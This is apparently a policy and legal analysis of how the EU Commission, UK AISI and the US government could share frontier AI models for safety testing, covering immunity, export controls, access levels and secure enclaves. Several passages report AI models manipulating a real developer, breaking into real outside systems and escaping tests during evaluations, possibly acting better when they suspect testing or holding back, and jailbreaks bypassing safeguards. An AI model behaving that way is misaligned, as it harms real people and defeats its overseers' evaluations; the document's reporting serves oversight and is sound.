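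State immunity would make it harder to sue Britain in a Belgian or French court. A country's courts generally cannot hear claims against another state over its sovereign acts, although they can hear claims over its commercial dealings. The immunity also covers officials for their official work, since a claimant could otherwise avoid it by suing them instead. Testing a model for public dangers looks like a sovereign act, but selling a testing service looks more like commerce, so whether Britain is immune could depend on the legal form of the arrangement. Even a claimant who wins may be unable to collect, because a separate immunity protects most government property from seizure. Britain could waive both immunities in writing beforehand.

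The developer's best chance is probably in the British courts, where state immunity would not protect the British government. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 allows civil claims against the government. English law also protects confidential information without a contract if the recipient knew or should have known that it was confidential. The developer could therefore sue over a leak even though it had never agreed to let UK AISI test the model.

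British criminal law may also apply. Under section 3 of the Official Secrets Act 1989, a civil servant commits an offence by making a damaging disclosure of confidential information that came from another state or an international organisation. The EU appears to meet the Act's definition of an international organisation, because only states are members. It is less clear that the section covers information that the British government receives directly from the developer's servers, so the Commission would do well to receive the material first and pass it on, or to state in writing that the material is its own. A prosecution needs the consent of the Attorney General, who is a member of the British government, so the Commission would have to trust that government to use the most serious penalty for a British leak.

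### Freedom of information and trade secrets

UK AISI is part of a government department, so Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. The Act does not cover information a department holds solely for someone else. In the hypothetical case, the terms of the appointment should therefore establish that the institute holds the material solely for the Commission. If that fails, the department can still rely on exemptions. The exemption for information received in confidence is absolute, but those for commercial interests and for confidential information from international organisations require the department to weigh the public interest.

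The Commission has its own law on public access to documents, Regulation 1049/2001, with exceptions for commercial interests and investigations. A journalist who fails to get documents from the Commission could send the same request to the British government. The two could promise to consult each other before releasing anything, but each would have to answer under its own law, and a British tribunal would not have to follow the Commission's view.

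Trade-secret law differs less, because Britain implemented the EU's 2016 directive before leaving the EU. An American developer could also try suing under American law, but Britain would again claim immunity. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the AI Act for treating confidential disclosure to regulators like public disclosure, although disclosure to a regulator bound by strict legal duties is much less dangerous to a company. That is a fair point against developers who treat every inspection as a leak, but it is weaker when the inspectors are in another country, because their legal duties reassure the company only if somebody can enforce them.

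### What the Commission can share with foreign regulators

Article 78(5) of the AI Act covers sharing with foreign governments, but it fits the hypothetical case badly. It lets the Commission exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" when the exchange is necessary and complies with international and trade agreements. The foreign authority must also be covered by a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection.

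UK AISI is not a regulator, but Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, already has a relationship with DG CNECT, the Commission department that contains the AI Office. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the two signed an administrative arrangement in May 2024 to support their laws on online platforms through joint training, expert dialogues and studies. That arrangement does not cover frontier models, and Ofcom would need further permission to pass anything on to UK AISI. The UK Parliament could solve the problem by giving UK AISI a limited regulatory role, though this would do some harm to its relations with developers.

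Article 78(5) also covers the exchange of information. Documents and test results are plainly information, and source code and weights probably are too, but a live connection to a model on the developer's servers is harder to describe that way. The provision therefore seems better suited to sending the UK government a finished report than to having it run the test. Appointing the testers under Article 92(2) would avoid both difficulties, because they would work for the Commission rather than receive its files as a foreign authority.

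The confidentiality arrangement would still be useful, since the two sides will want to discuss results. Britain and the EU have had an agreement on exchanging classified information since 2021, but a company's business secrets are not normally classified, so the two sides would probably need a new arrangement for those.

### Four legal forms compared

The Commission and Britain could use one or more of four legal forms for the hypothetical arrangement. The table lists treaties and memoranda separately because only treaties are normally binding.

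| Form | Who owes what to whom | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The expert owes the Commission independence, secrecy and secure handling | The Commission ends the appointment; a claim for damages is uncertain |
| Procurement contract | The British department owes the Commission a service on agreed terms | The Commission can end the contract and claim damages in the agreed court |
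| Secondment | The official owes loyalty and secrecy to the Commission while remaining a British employee | The Commission sends the official home; the British employer can take disciplinary action |
| Treaty | Britain and the EU owe each other whatever the treaty provides | They use the treaty's dispute procedure or suspend cooperation |
| Memorandum | Usually neither side has a legal duty | One side complains or stops cooperating |

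A contract gives the Commission the most control, because it can set damages for a leak, require audits of UK AISI's security, waive immunity and name a court. Britain and the EU have both joined a 2005 Hague convention that helps enforce judgments from a court chosen in a commercial contract. Britain might object to using the EU's own court, but the two sides could agree on arbitration instead. Payment would also make the testing look more commercial, which would weaken any later claim to immunity.

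However, a procurement tender can take months, and UK AISI might have to compete with private testing firms. CCIA Europe wanted an open procurement for every expert, which would be fairer to bidders but too slow for a dangerous new model. A framework contract, signed in advance and used when needed, would avoid most of the delay. The Commission would first have to confirm that its procurement rules allow a British government department to bid for such sensitive work.

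Secondment would avoid the question of whether a foreign institute can be an independent expert, because a British official would join the Commission's team in Brussels and work under its direction. The Commission would also not have to send the model abroad. Governments are familiar with the idea. In October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announced that Britain and Canada would explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The Commission's scheme for seconded national experts is mainly for officials from EU and nearby associated countries, so a British secondee might need an exception.

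A skilled tester is less useful on secondment, without the rest of the institute. The official could bring UK AISI's public evaluation tools, which non-profits around the world already use, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The secret tests, computing budget and secure facilities would stay in London unless Britain agreed to provide them separately. The official would also return home knowing the developer's secrets, and would probably go back to testing its competitors.

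AI institutes usually cooperate through memoranda because officials can sign them quickly. The Commission's services and Singapore's digital ministry have signed an administrative arrangement to begin cooperation between the AI Office and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, according to EU Reporter's *EU and Singapore strengthen co-operation on AI safety*. Britain's agreement with the Australian Government is also a memorandum. Such a document could set out how the Commission and UK AISI intend to work together, but it could not override Article 78 or give a developer's secrets enforceable protection.

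A treaty could settle immunity, courts, urgent warnings and freedom-of-information requests together. But the Council of the EU would have to authorise the negotiations and the signature, the European Parliament might have to consent, and several generations of models could come out before the treaty took effect. Unless the treaty provided otherwise, testers would also still need to be appointed under Article 92(2), which determines who may test on the Commission's behalf.

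The most workable version of the hypothetical arrangement would combine a place on the Commission's standing list with a framework contract. The Commission would appoint named British staff for each evaluation, and the contract would require their department to supply the facilities and accept responsibility for leaks. The two sides could sign a treaty later if they found the arrangement worth keeping.

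### If Britain had the access and the EU ran the test

In the reverse case, also hypothetical, a developer gives UK AISI early access to a model under a voluntary agreement, and the institute invites an EU body to test it. This has become more plausible since October 2026, when, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the US government dropped its request that American developers withhold unreleased models from UK AISI. The reported change concerns sharing with Britain and does not show that Washington would welcome European testers as well.

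The EU would bring some testing experience. In July 2025, the AI Office was one of three members of the international network to run cybersecurity tests on AI agents in a joint exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). This was a year before its enforcement powers began, so it can evidently take part in testing without a formal demand under Article 92. Working through Britain could also let it see a model before release, when its own legal power probably does not apply.

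The EU body would not be testing under Article 92(2), so the rules on independent experts would not apply, and it would need the developer's consent instead. *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that developers keep substantial contractual leverage over the terms of voluntary evaluations, and here the developer could use it to exclude the EU body. If UK AISI let European staff in without permission, the developer could sue the British government for breach of contract or breach of confidence, so Britain would carry most of the legal risk of a test that mainly benefited the EU.

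A developer that trusted the AI Office's security would still hesitate, because the AI Office is also its regulator. The developer could ask the Commission to promise not to use anything from the test in a case against it. The Commission might agree not to use the results as evidence, but it could hardly promise to ignore a serious danger its staff had seen. It could also formally demand the same information as soon as the model went on sale.

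ENISA would be easier for a developer to accept, since it cannot fine the developer under the AI Act. The developer would still want to know whether ENISA could pass its findings to the AI Office and which courts could hear a claim over a leak. A protocol to the EU treaties gives EU staff immunity for their official acts in the member states, but Britain is no longer a member, so Britain and the EU would have to agree on the status of visiting testers. A single agreement between the developer, the British government and ENISA could cover all of this and name the people allowed to use the model. The developer would have to sign it before the European testers arrived.

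## How the developer's home government can block the transfer

Even if a developer is willing to let an ally's staff test its model and the allies have settled every question of confidentiality, the developer's home government can still stop the test. For most frontier models that government is the United States, which intervened twice in 2026. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order carried criminal penalties, although its legal basis was doubtful. In September a White House office asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The request had no known penalty, but at least Anthropic seems to have complied.

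### When access to a model is an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of civilian technology with military uses. Under the department's regulations, sending technology out of the United States is an export, and passing it from one foreign country to another is a re-export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that under the "deemed export" rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil also counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Foreign persons include organisations incorporated outside the United States.

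Moving the testers to America would therefore not avoid the export rules. If a British official examined a model's source code at CAISI's offices, the developer would be exporting the code to Britain. If the Commission obtained an American model's weights and sent them to London, it would be re-exporting them.

A developer can probably send weights to British testers without a licence unless the US Commerce Department intervenes. In its last days, the Biden administration published a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025.

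Most testers only send prompts to the developer's servers and get replies, and it is doubtful that this counts as an export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, provided no technology or source code was transferred. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give the department power over remote access. The law firm reasons that Congress would hardly need such a bill if the department already had that power.

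Commerce's best reply would be that access gradually gives away the technology through distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review finds this argument unconvincing because the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the runnable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. The argument is even weaker against an allied institute that runs a limited set of tests and has no interest in copying the model.

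Commerce has a stronger case for blocking a transfer when testers receive more than the model's replies. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that government researchers had received non-public configurations and internal security information from Anthropic by September 2025. Some of that information could count as technology even if a session of prompts and replies does not. The weights and source code that the Commission can demand under the AI Act could also count.

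The regulations contain standing exceptions for allies. One, Strategic Trade Authorization, lets exporters send many controlled items to more than thirty friendly countries without an individual licence. In 2024 Commerce also removed many licence requirements for Britain and Australia to support the AUKUS defence partnership. These exceptions help with items on the ordinary control list, but they did not protect British testers in June 2026 because Commerce used a different instrument.

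### The June order

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 only to trusted partners (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). UK AISI had already worked on both models, and a British minister told the House of Lords that it was one of a handful of organisations with access to them before release (Westminster Brief, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

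At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence. Just Security notes that the department has regularly sent such letters to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This one required an individual licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model. It threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the text. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not separate foreign users from American ones that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

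The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, and it said other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly raised the matter with the administration, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

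Commerce cited two legal grounds. The first is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second ground is a poor fit for a worldwide ban. Commerce could argue that a model can reach China through an ally, but it did not do so in the letter. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreign person, regardless of country.

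The procedure was also open to challenge. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the Act requires for emerging technologies. They also asked which outside evaluators had contributed to the decision (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

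Allied governments lost access along with everyone else. The order made no exception for UK AISI, so any further British testing of the two models presumably stopped. The EU lost the access to Mythos that Anthropic had just offered it. Downing Street asked for an exemption over the weekend after the order, but a source close to President Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one.

Commerce reversed the order in two steps. On 26 June it sent a second letter lifting the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, and for the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick had found appropriate safeguards in place. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the approved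 organisations were all American. UK AISI therefore could not use Mythos 5, although a French engineer at an approved American company could.

Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 was back on public sale the next day. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) attributes the decision to a Commerce review of the security concerns. The department was also under pressure from the cybersecurity industry and from a lawsuit that an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had filed on 23 June. It is unclear how much either influenced the decision. The withdrawal left the customer with no ban to overturn, so the dispute over remote access remains unresolved. UK AISI was testing Mythos 5 by late July.

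A legal power like the Commission's would not have solved the problem. A developer that received both an Article 92 demand and an order like the one in June would have to choose between a European fine and American criminal penalties. It would almost certainly obey the American order, because its executives and most of its business are in the United States. It could apply for a licence to comply with the Commission's demand, but Commerce would then decide whether the Commission got the model.

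### Orders and requests

The US government can also restrict access to a model without issuing an order. In late June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. It shared the partners' names with the government and called the arrangement a short-term step. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story, reported in July that officials were deciding which companies and agencies could use new models. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases.

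The September request was of this informal kind.

| | June order | September request |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Commerce Department | Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House |
| Addressed to | Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Claimed legal basis | Export Control Reform Act and its regulations | None made public |
| Penalty for refusing | Criminal and civil penalties | None made public |
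| Ally's way to regain access | A licence or an exemption | Persuading the White House |
| End | Formal withdrawal on 30 June | Reversal reported by the Telegraph on 11 October |

A developer can lawfully refuse a request, but after June both companies knew that Commerce could stop a model's foreign sales in an evening. Few companies would take that risk for a British testing body. The threat of an order is probably the main reason a developer would comply, even though the order might not survive in court.

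An informal request can be harder for an ally to deal with than an order. Britain could read the June letter once Bloomberg had published it, and a court could have ruled on whether it was lawful. In September, Britain and the developers had no licence to apply for, and the White House published no criteria for ending the restriction. The developers did not have to explain themselves either. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

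### The September request and its reversal

When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without a UK AISI test, it said it was working with the US government to expand access at home and abroad. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which UK AISI had tested before launch. On 22 September Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

Politico reported the White House request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Stan (2026) summarises both stories in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Kelly understood the request to cover the models launched on 22 September.

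The timing of the White House's request is unclear, so its connection to Mythos 5.1 is uncertain. Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing models and that this led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Politico reported more cautiously that the White House had made a request and Anthropic appeared to have agreed to it. If the request came before 1 September, it is odd that UK AISI still got GPT-6 Astra, unless American agencies had already finished with that model or had not yet approached OpenAI. Anthropic may also have held Mythos 5.1 back on its own initiative, having lost two models to an export order in June.

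A senior official told Politico that reviewing models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of Fable 5, in which the US government and UK AISI both tested the safeguards in the weeks before launch. They may have tested one after the other, but Anthropic did not say so.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The delay was longer for Mythos 5.1, which had launched 40 days before the second report.

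The administration gave no public reason for the change. According to Butcher, the Telegraph credited private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. This is plausible, but British sources had an interest in claiming credit, and Britain's lobbying in June had failed. The Straits Times, which carried Reuters' report, describes the reversal as part of a general softening of the administration's position on AI safety. Two days earlier, a new presidential task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. American agencies may also have finished reviewing the models they were worried about.

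### Should the home government test first?

The official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. This is partly reasonable, because a model like Mythos can find unknown flaws in widely used software, and American agencies would like to fix their own systems before more people have the tool. Each extra connection also gives intruders another way in.

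After the July incident at UK AISI, an American official might also reasonably hesitate to put an even newer model into the institute's test environment. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in 122 attempts at attacks on simulated company networks, the institute found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten runs, and that Mythos 5, with its safety filters off, tried to manipulate a real software developer. But models also escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests that summer, so American testing was not obviously safer.

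The US security case for blocking a transfer also depends on the developer's release plan. If the developer is about to sell a model worldwide, keeping it from a British testing team for the last few weeks before release does little for American security, because attackers will soon be able to use it too. The case is much stronger for a restricted model such as Mythos 5.1, where a delay limits who has the capability, but these are also the models that allies most need to understand.

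The immediate effect on the British is lost testing time. UK AISI can still find problems after a launch, but eWeek notes that it then misses the period in which the developer can change the safeguards before anyone uses the model. Earlier findings by government testers had led Anthropic to improve its defences. When the model is on general sale, each week of delay leaves customers exposed to flaws that British testers might have caught.

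If it blocked the transfer, the United States would also lose British findings. The Next Web reports that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said UK AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. In April UK AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. American agencies planning their defences would want to know about such a result before release. CAISI has classified facilities and a long list of its own evaluations, so it might reach the same result alone, but a second team is an easy way to check a decision as large as the one in June.

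British testing did not prevent that decision, though. UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a method that broadly unlocks the model's cyber abilities. Three days after launch, Commerce acted on a much narrower report. British findings are useful to Washington only if the officials who make these decisions read them.

The damage to trust is harder to measure. Chatham House argues that restricting allied institutes weakens the evidence and cooperation governments would need in a shared crisis. In June, Narayan complained that another country's decision had cut Britain off from the most advanced AI (Ingham, 2026, *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*). Allies have since taken steps to reduce their dependence on American access.

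Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expects more restrictions. He argues that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and can see a British-led network of institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relies on UK AISI for more than two years "unserious". The October reversal is evidence against the strong version of this view, but a single reversal is weak evidence of a settled policy.

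### A fixed order with a deadline

The two governments could agree on an order of review. Trump's executive order of 2 June offers a timetable, inviting developers to submit models for up to 30 days of vetting before release. The administration had reportedly cut this period from 90 days after lobbying. American agencies could take the first 15 days and UK AISI the next 15. UK AISI would get access automatically unless the US government gave a written reason for an extension. Neither government has announced such a plan.

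Two weeks would be enough for useful cyber-attack tests. UK AISI carried out its 122 attempts in July in four days, though it had spent far longer building the tests. Biological tests or a search for weaknesses in safeguards might need more time. It is important to guarantee the British a minimum testing period before launch. A deadline for the American review alone would not do this, because the review could take all 30 days and the developer could launch the next day.

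A timetable like this would answer the US concern if the concern is about reviewing models. Securing American systems takes much longer, because agencies and companies can take months to patch old software, and a new model may find more flaws before they finish. If Britain had to wait until US systems were secure, it might wait indefinitely. It would be better to let UK AISI start testing after the review, on condition that it kept any newly found flaws confidential while the Americans fixed them. Britain would need an exception for flaws that put its own hospitals or power grid in immediate danger.

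Restricted models need a separate rule because they may never have a general release date. The deadline could be counted from the date the developer first gives the model to an outside organisation. Under that rule, UK AISI would have received Mythos 5.1 by mid-September.

Britain would also need protection from another order like the June letter. University of Surrey researchers recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. A political promise would not be enough if Commerce could still send a letter that covers every foreign national. The annex to the June letter shows that Commerce can exempt named organisations and their foreign staff from a licence requirement, so Commerce could agree in advance to name UK AISI in any future order. The developer could then keep the British connection open without risking prosecution.

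Washington would give up some control for this, and it had mixed reasons for the September request. The official who spoke to Politico about securing American systems also justified the policy by saying "they're American companies". Deadlines and security conditions can address the security concern. If the companies being American matters more to the White House, it has little reason to accept a deadline.

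## How a test is run when the model and the testers belong to different parties

In a government test of a frontier model, the model usually runs on the developer's servers. If it works as an agent, the testers' machines carry out the commands it issues, such as a network scan. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that the institute runs these commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach. The testers therefore control most of what the model can do to the outside world, even though the developer controls the model itself.

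When a government obtains access to a model for someone else to test, the process has to include that government as an intermediary between the developer and the testers. If, as before, the Commission obtained access to an American model and UK AISI tested it from London, most of the steps would be the same as in an ordinary test.

### From login to score

The testers first need credentials, the keys that let their software use the model. The Commission could pass its own credentials to London, but it would be better for the developer to issue separate ones to each British tester. The developer's records would then show who did what, and it could cut off a careless tester without shutting out the Commission. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) suggest two controls that other industries use: temporary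 accounts that expire automatically, and permissions that cover only what the evaluator's job requires.

The testers also need to know which version of the model they have. Developers update models often, and Charnock and colleagues point out that nobody can independently repeat a test without stable access to the same version. The Commission could name the version in its demand, and the testers could ask the same few questions each day to check whether the model had changed.

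UK AISI would supply the questions and tasks. If these were sent over an ordinary connection, they would pass through the developer's servers, where the developer could read them unless the Commission used its power to have logging disabled. Even then, the testers would mostly have to take the developer's word that it had complied.

Disabling the developer's logs removes one way to find accidents that the testers missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cyber evaluations built by a single outside partner. A configuration error had connected the models to the internet, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. It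 found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, a non-profit evaluator. If the developer kept no log of the British test, UK AISI would have to keep a complete one, since nobody else could search for such an accident afterwards.

Some tests are simple to score. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a standard cyber exercise, the agent either retrieves a hidden piece of data or fails. Other tests, such as those with free-text answers about biology, need an expert or another model to grade them. Even a clear score can mislead if the model cheated, so somebody also has to read the transcripts.

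Competent reviewers can disagree about what a test shows. UK AISI and Anthropic both studied why Mythos 5 attacked real people during a test in July 2026. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they suspected they were being tested. The Commission could face a similar dispute when deciding whether to restrict a model, so it would need at least a few of its own staff who can read a transcript critically, even if the British ran every test.

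### What testers can miss at each level of access

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which combine access to the model with information about it. With black-box access, testers can send inputs to the model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of its inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets testers see all the internals and retrain the model on data of their choice. The table lists each definition and the gaps that follow from it.

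| Level | What testers get | What they can miss | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | Abilities that their prompts fail to bring out; weak points in safeguards they know little about | Minor updates and models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | Abilities and flaws that only retraining or a full view of the internals would expose | Models with a significant jump in capability |
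| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | Whatever they lack the time or skill to look for | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

According to the paper, the levels correspond to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The Code does not specify what each standard requires. External evaluators mostly get black-box access today.

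Testers need less access to show that a model is dangerous than to show that it is safe. If a model completes a simulated attack on a company network, black-box testing is enough to prove that it can. If it fails, it may still be capable, because the testers may have prompted it badly or it may have held back. Access to a version without safeguards and to the model's written reasoning reduces this uncertainty, and the reasoning can help testers tell a refusal from a real limit. A government that wants to rely on a reassuring result should probably insist on at least AL2.

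Testers in London may be able to do white-box testing without receiving the weights. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that let outsiders use some grey-box and white-box methods while the weights stay with the developer. The Commission could demand such an interface and avoid exporting the weights, which are the most sensitive thing to export.

Time is another constraint. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest external assessments take more than 20 working days. Adding a third party would use up some of that time, because the Commission, UK AISI and the developer would all have to approve the accounts and the secure connection. They should do this before the testing period begins. In a week, testers can run a prepared set of tasks, but they may not have time to find a mistake in their set-up and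 rerun everything.

### What allied institutes have tested together

The joint British and American tests of 2024 covered Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. AISI published the results in November and December. The developers supplied the models, and staff from both institutes helped test them.

Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that Claude far outperformed other models in biological research, and that o1 had reliability problems and trouble with tools. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* describes an AISI report on an Anthropic model, apparently the same model. With access to bioinformatics software, it matched and sometimes exceeded human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. Publicly available jailbreaks bypassed its safeguards in most cases.

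These accounts give a single verdict on each model, which is weak evidence that the two institutes agreed. The institutes may have reached the same result separately, or divided the work and checked little of each other's. Because o1 had trouble with tools, a team that worked around the problem could have scored it much higher than a team that didn't, and a joint verdict would hide this. Separate scores on the same tasks would be more useful to an ally deciding whether to rely on another's tests.

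UK AISI's work on safeguards is easier to check because the developer or an ally can repeat a successful attack without having to trust the tester. A successful attack proves that a defence has a hole, but a failed one proves much less. In September 2025 the institute described continuing voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI to improve the security of their models. The companies kept control of the models and gave testers access to attack the defences. By the end of 2025 UK AISI had found some way past the safeguards of every system it tested, although protection was improving, according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

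The international network's joint exercises involve more countries. In the July 2025 exercise on agents, which the AI Office joined, Singapore's institute led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led those for cyber-attacks. The Singapore-led part covered nine languages and examined how well models can judge an agent's behaviour. The organisers were mainly interested in problems of method rather than the models' scores. An exercise like this can use any model that all the members can run, so no government has to share privileged access. It also provides little evidence on whether allies would agree about a dangerous model.

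The network has since tried to make its members' results easier to compare. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes its first guidance document, completed in July, which covers the settings for running a model, the criteria for scoring it and the logs to keep.

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability, but this was again one shared conclusion.

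Allies could learn more about their disagreements by testing open-weight models separately. Anyone can download these models, so each government can run its own copy without asking for access. In the same month, AISI found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Both are close enough to the frontier for separate tests to show where two institutes' methods differ before the institutes have to agree on an unreleased model.

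### The secure-enclave trial

Some test questions are too secret to send through a developer's servers, and the weights are too valuable to send to most testers. A secure enclave could solve both problems. It is protected computing hardware in which two parties can run a joint calculation without seeing each other's data. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried one with UK AISI and Anthropic in a trial it published in November 2024. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe how it worked:

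1. Anthropic provided a model. UK AISI provided a dataset of biology questions and answers, and the code that would feed them to the model.
2. Both sides examined the code and approved it. Either could have refused.
3. The model and the dataset went into the enclave. UK AISI could not see the model's weights, and Anthropic could not see the dataset.
4. The enclave ran the evaluation in under two hours. It also produced certificates proving that it had run only the approved code.

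The trial used public stand-ins for both secrets, with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, as the model and a public dataset as the test data. Beers and Toner argue that the fundamental research problems are solved, although the largest models would need significant engineering work. The trial supports their claim as far as the procedure goes, but the two hours it took with GPT-2 don't show how long a frontier model would take.

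The trial also let Anthropic see the evaluation code. That mattered little here because the secrets were in the questions, but in an agent test the code may contain the whole simulated network and a way to attack it. OpenMined has been working on a version that would hide the code as well. The developer would then need another way to make sure the code could not copy out the model's weights, such as a strict limit on how much data leaves the enclave.

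Two governments could not reuse this arrangement unchanged, because the developer in the trial could veto any calculation, and the Commission could hardly accept that from a company it was investigating. Beers and Toner suggest legislation as a backstop when a company refuses important research, and the AI Act could serve that purpose for models on the EU market. The Commission and UK AISI would approve the test, and the developer could object only if the code put its weights at risk.

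The governments would also have to agree on where to put the hardware and whether to trust it. An enclave's certificates are only as reliable as the company that makes the chip, and most of the leading suppliers are American. An ally with secret test questions about weapons might want its own experts to inspect the equipment first.

An enclave that runs fixed, approved code suits a list of questions, but agents are harder to test in one because they write new commands as they work and need a network to act on. The simulated network would have to be inside the enclave too, or the connection to it would need its own protection. Charnock and colleagues also note the practical difficulty that all parties must be online at the same time.

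In an earlier OpenMined project, the French video platform Dailymotion gave outside researchers mock data so that they could write their code before it ran on the real data. To save time, an AI developer could likewise provide a small stand-in model, so that British testers could fix most of their errors before the real model entered the enclave.

For now, enclaves are therefore most promising for secret biology or chemistry questions. Cyber tests with agents will probably need an ordinary connection for some time.

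### Security risks of outside access

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, drew on 39 experts to work out what can go wrong when outsiders get access to a model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, group the dangers into seven categories. In plain terms, they are:

- model theft, in which someone steals the model itself;
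- capability reconstruction, in which someone uses what they learn from the model to recreate its abilities;
- model manipulation, or tampering with the model;
- jailbreaks and other ways around its safeguards;
- accidental exposure of sensitive information;
- credential compromise, in which an intruder gets hold of a tester's login;
- access persistence, in which access outlasts the test.

Any of these could lead to what the study calls weaponisation, the use of a model to do harm. The study, which Google supported, covers private evaluators and not government regulators, but a government tester's login is just as easy to steal.

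The security risk depends on the type of access. With black-box access, British testers never hold the weights, so they can't lose them. Grey-box access reveals more about the model. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used word probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture.

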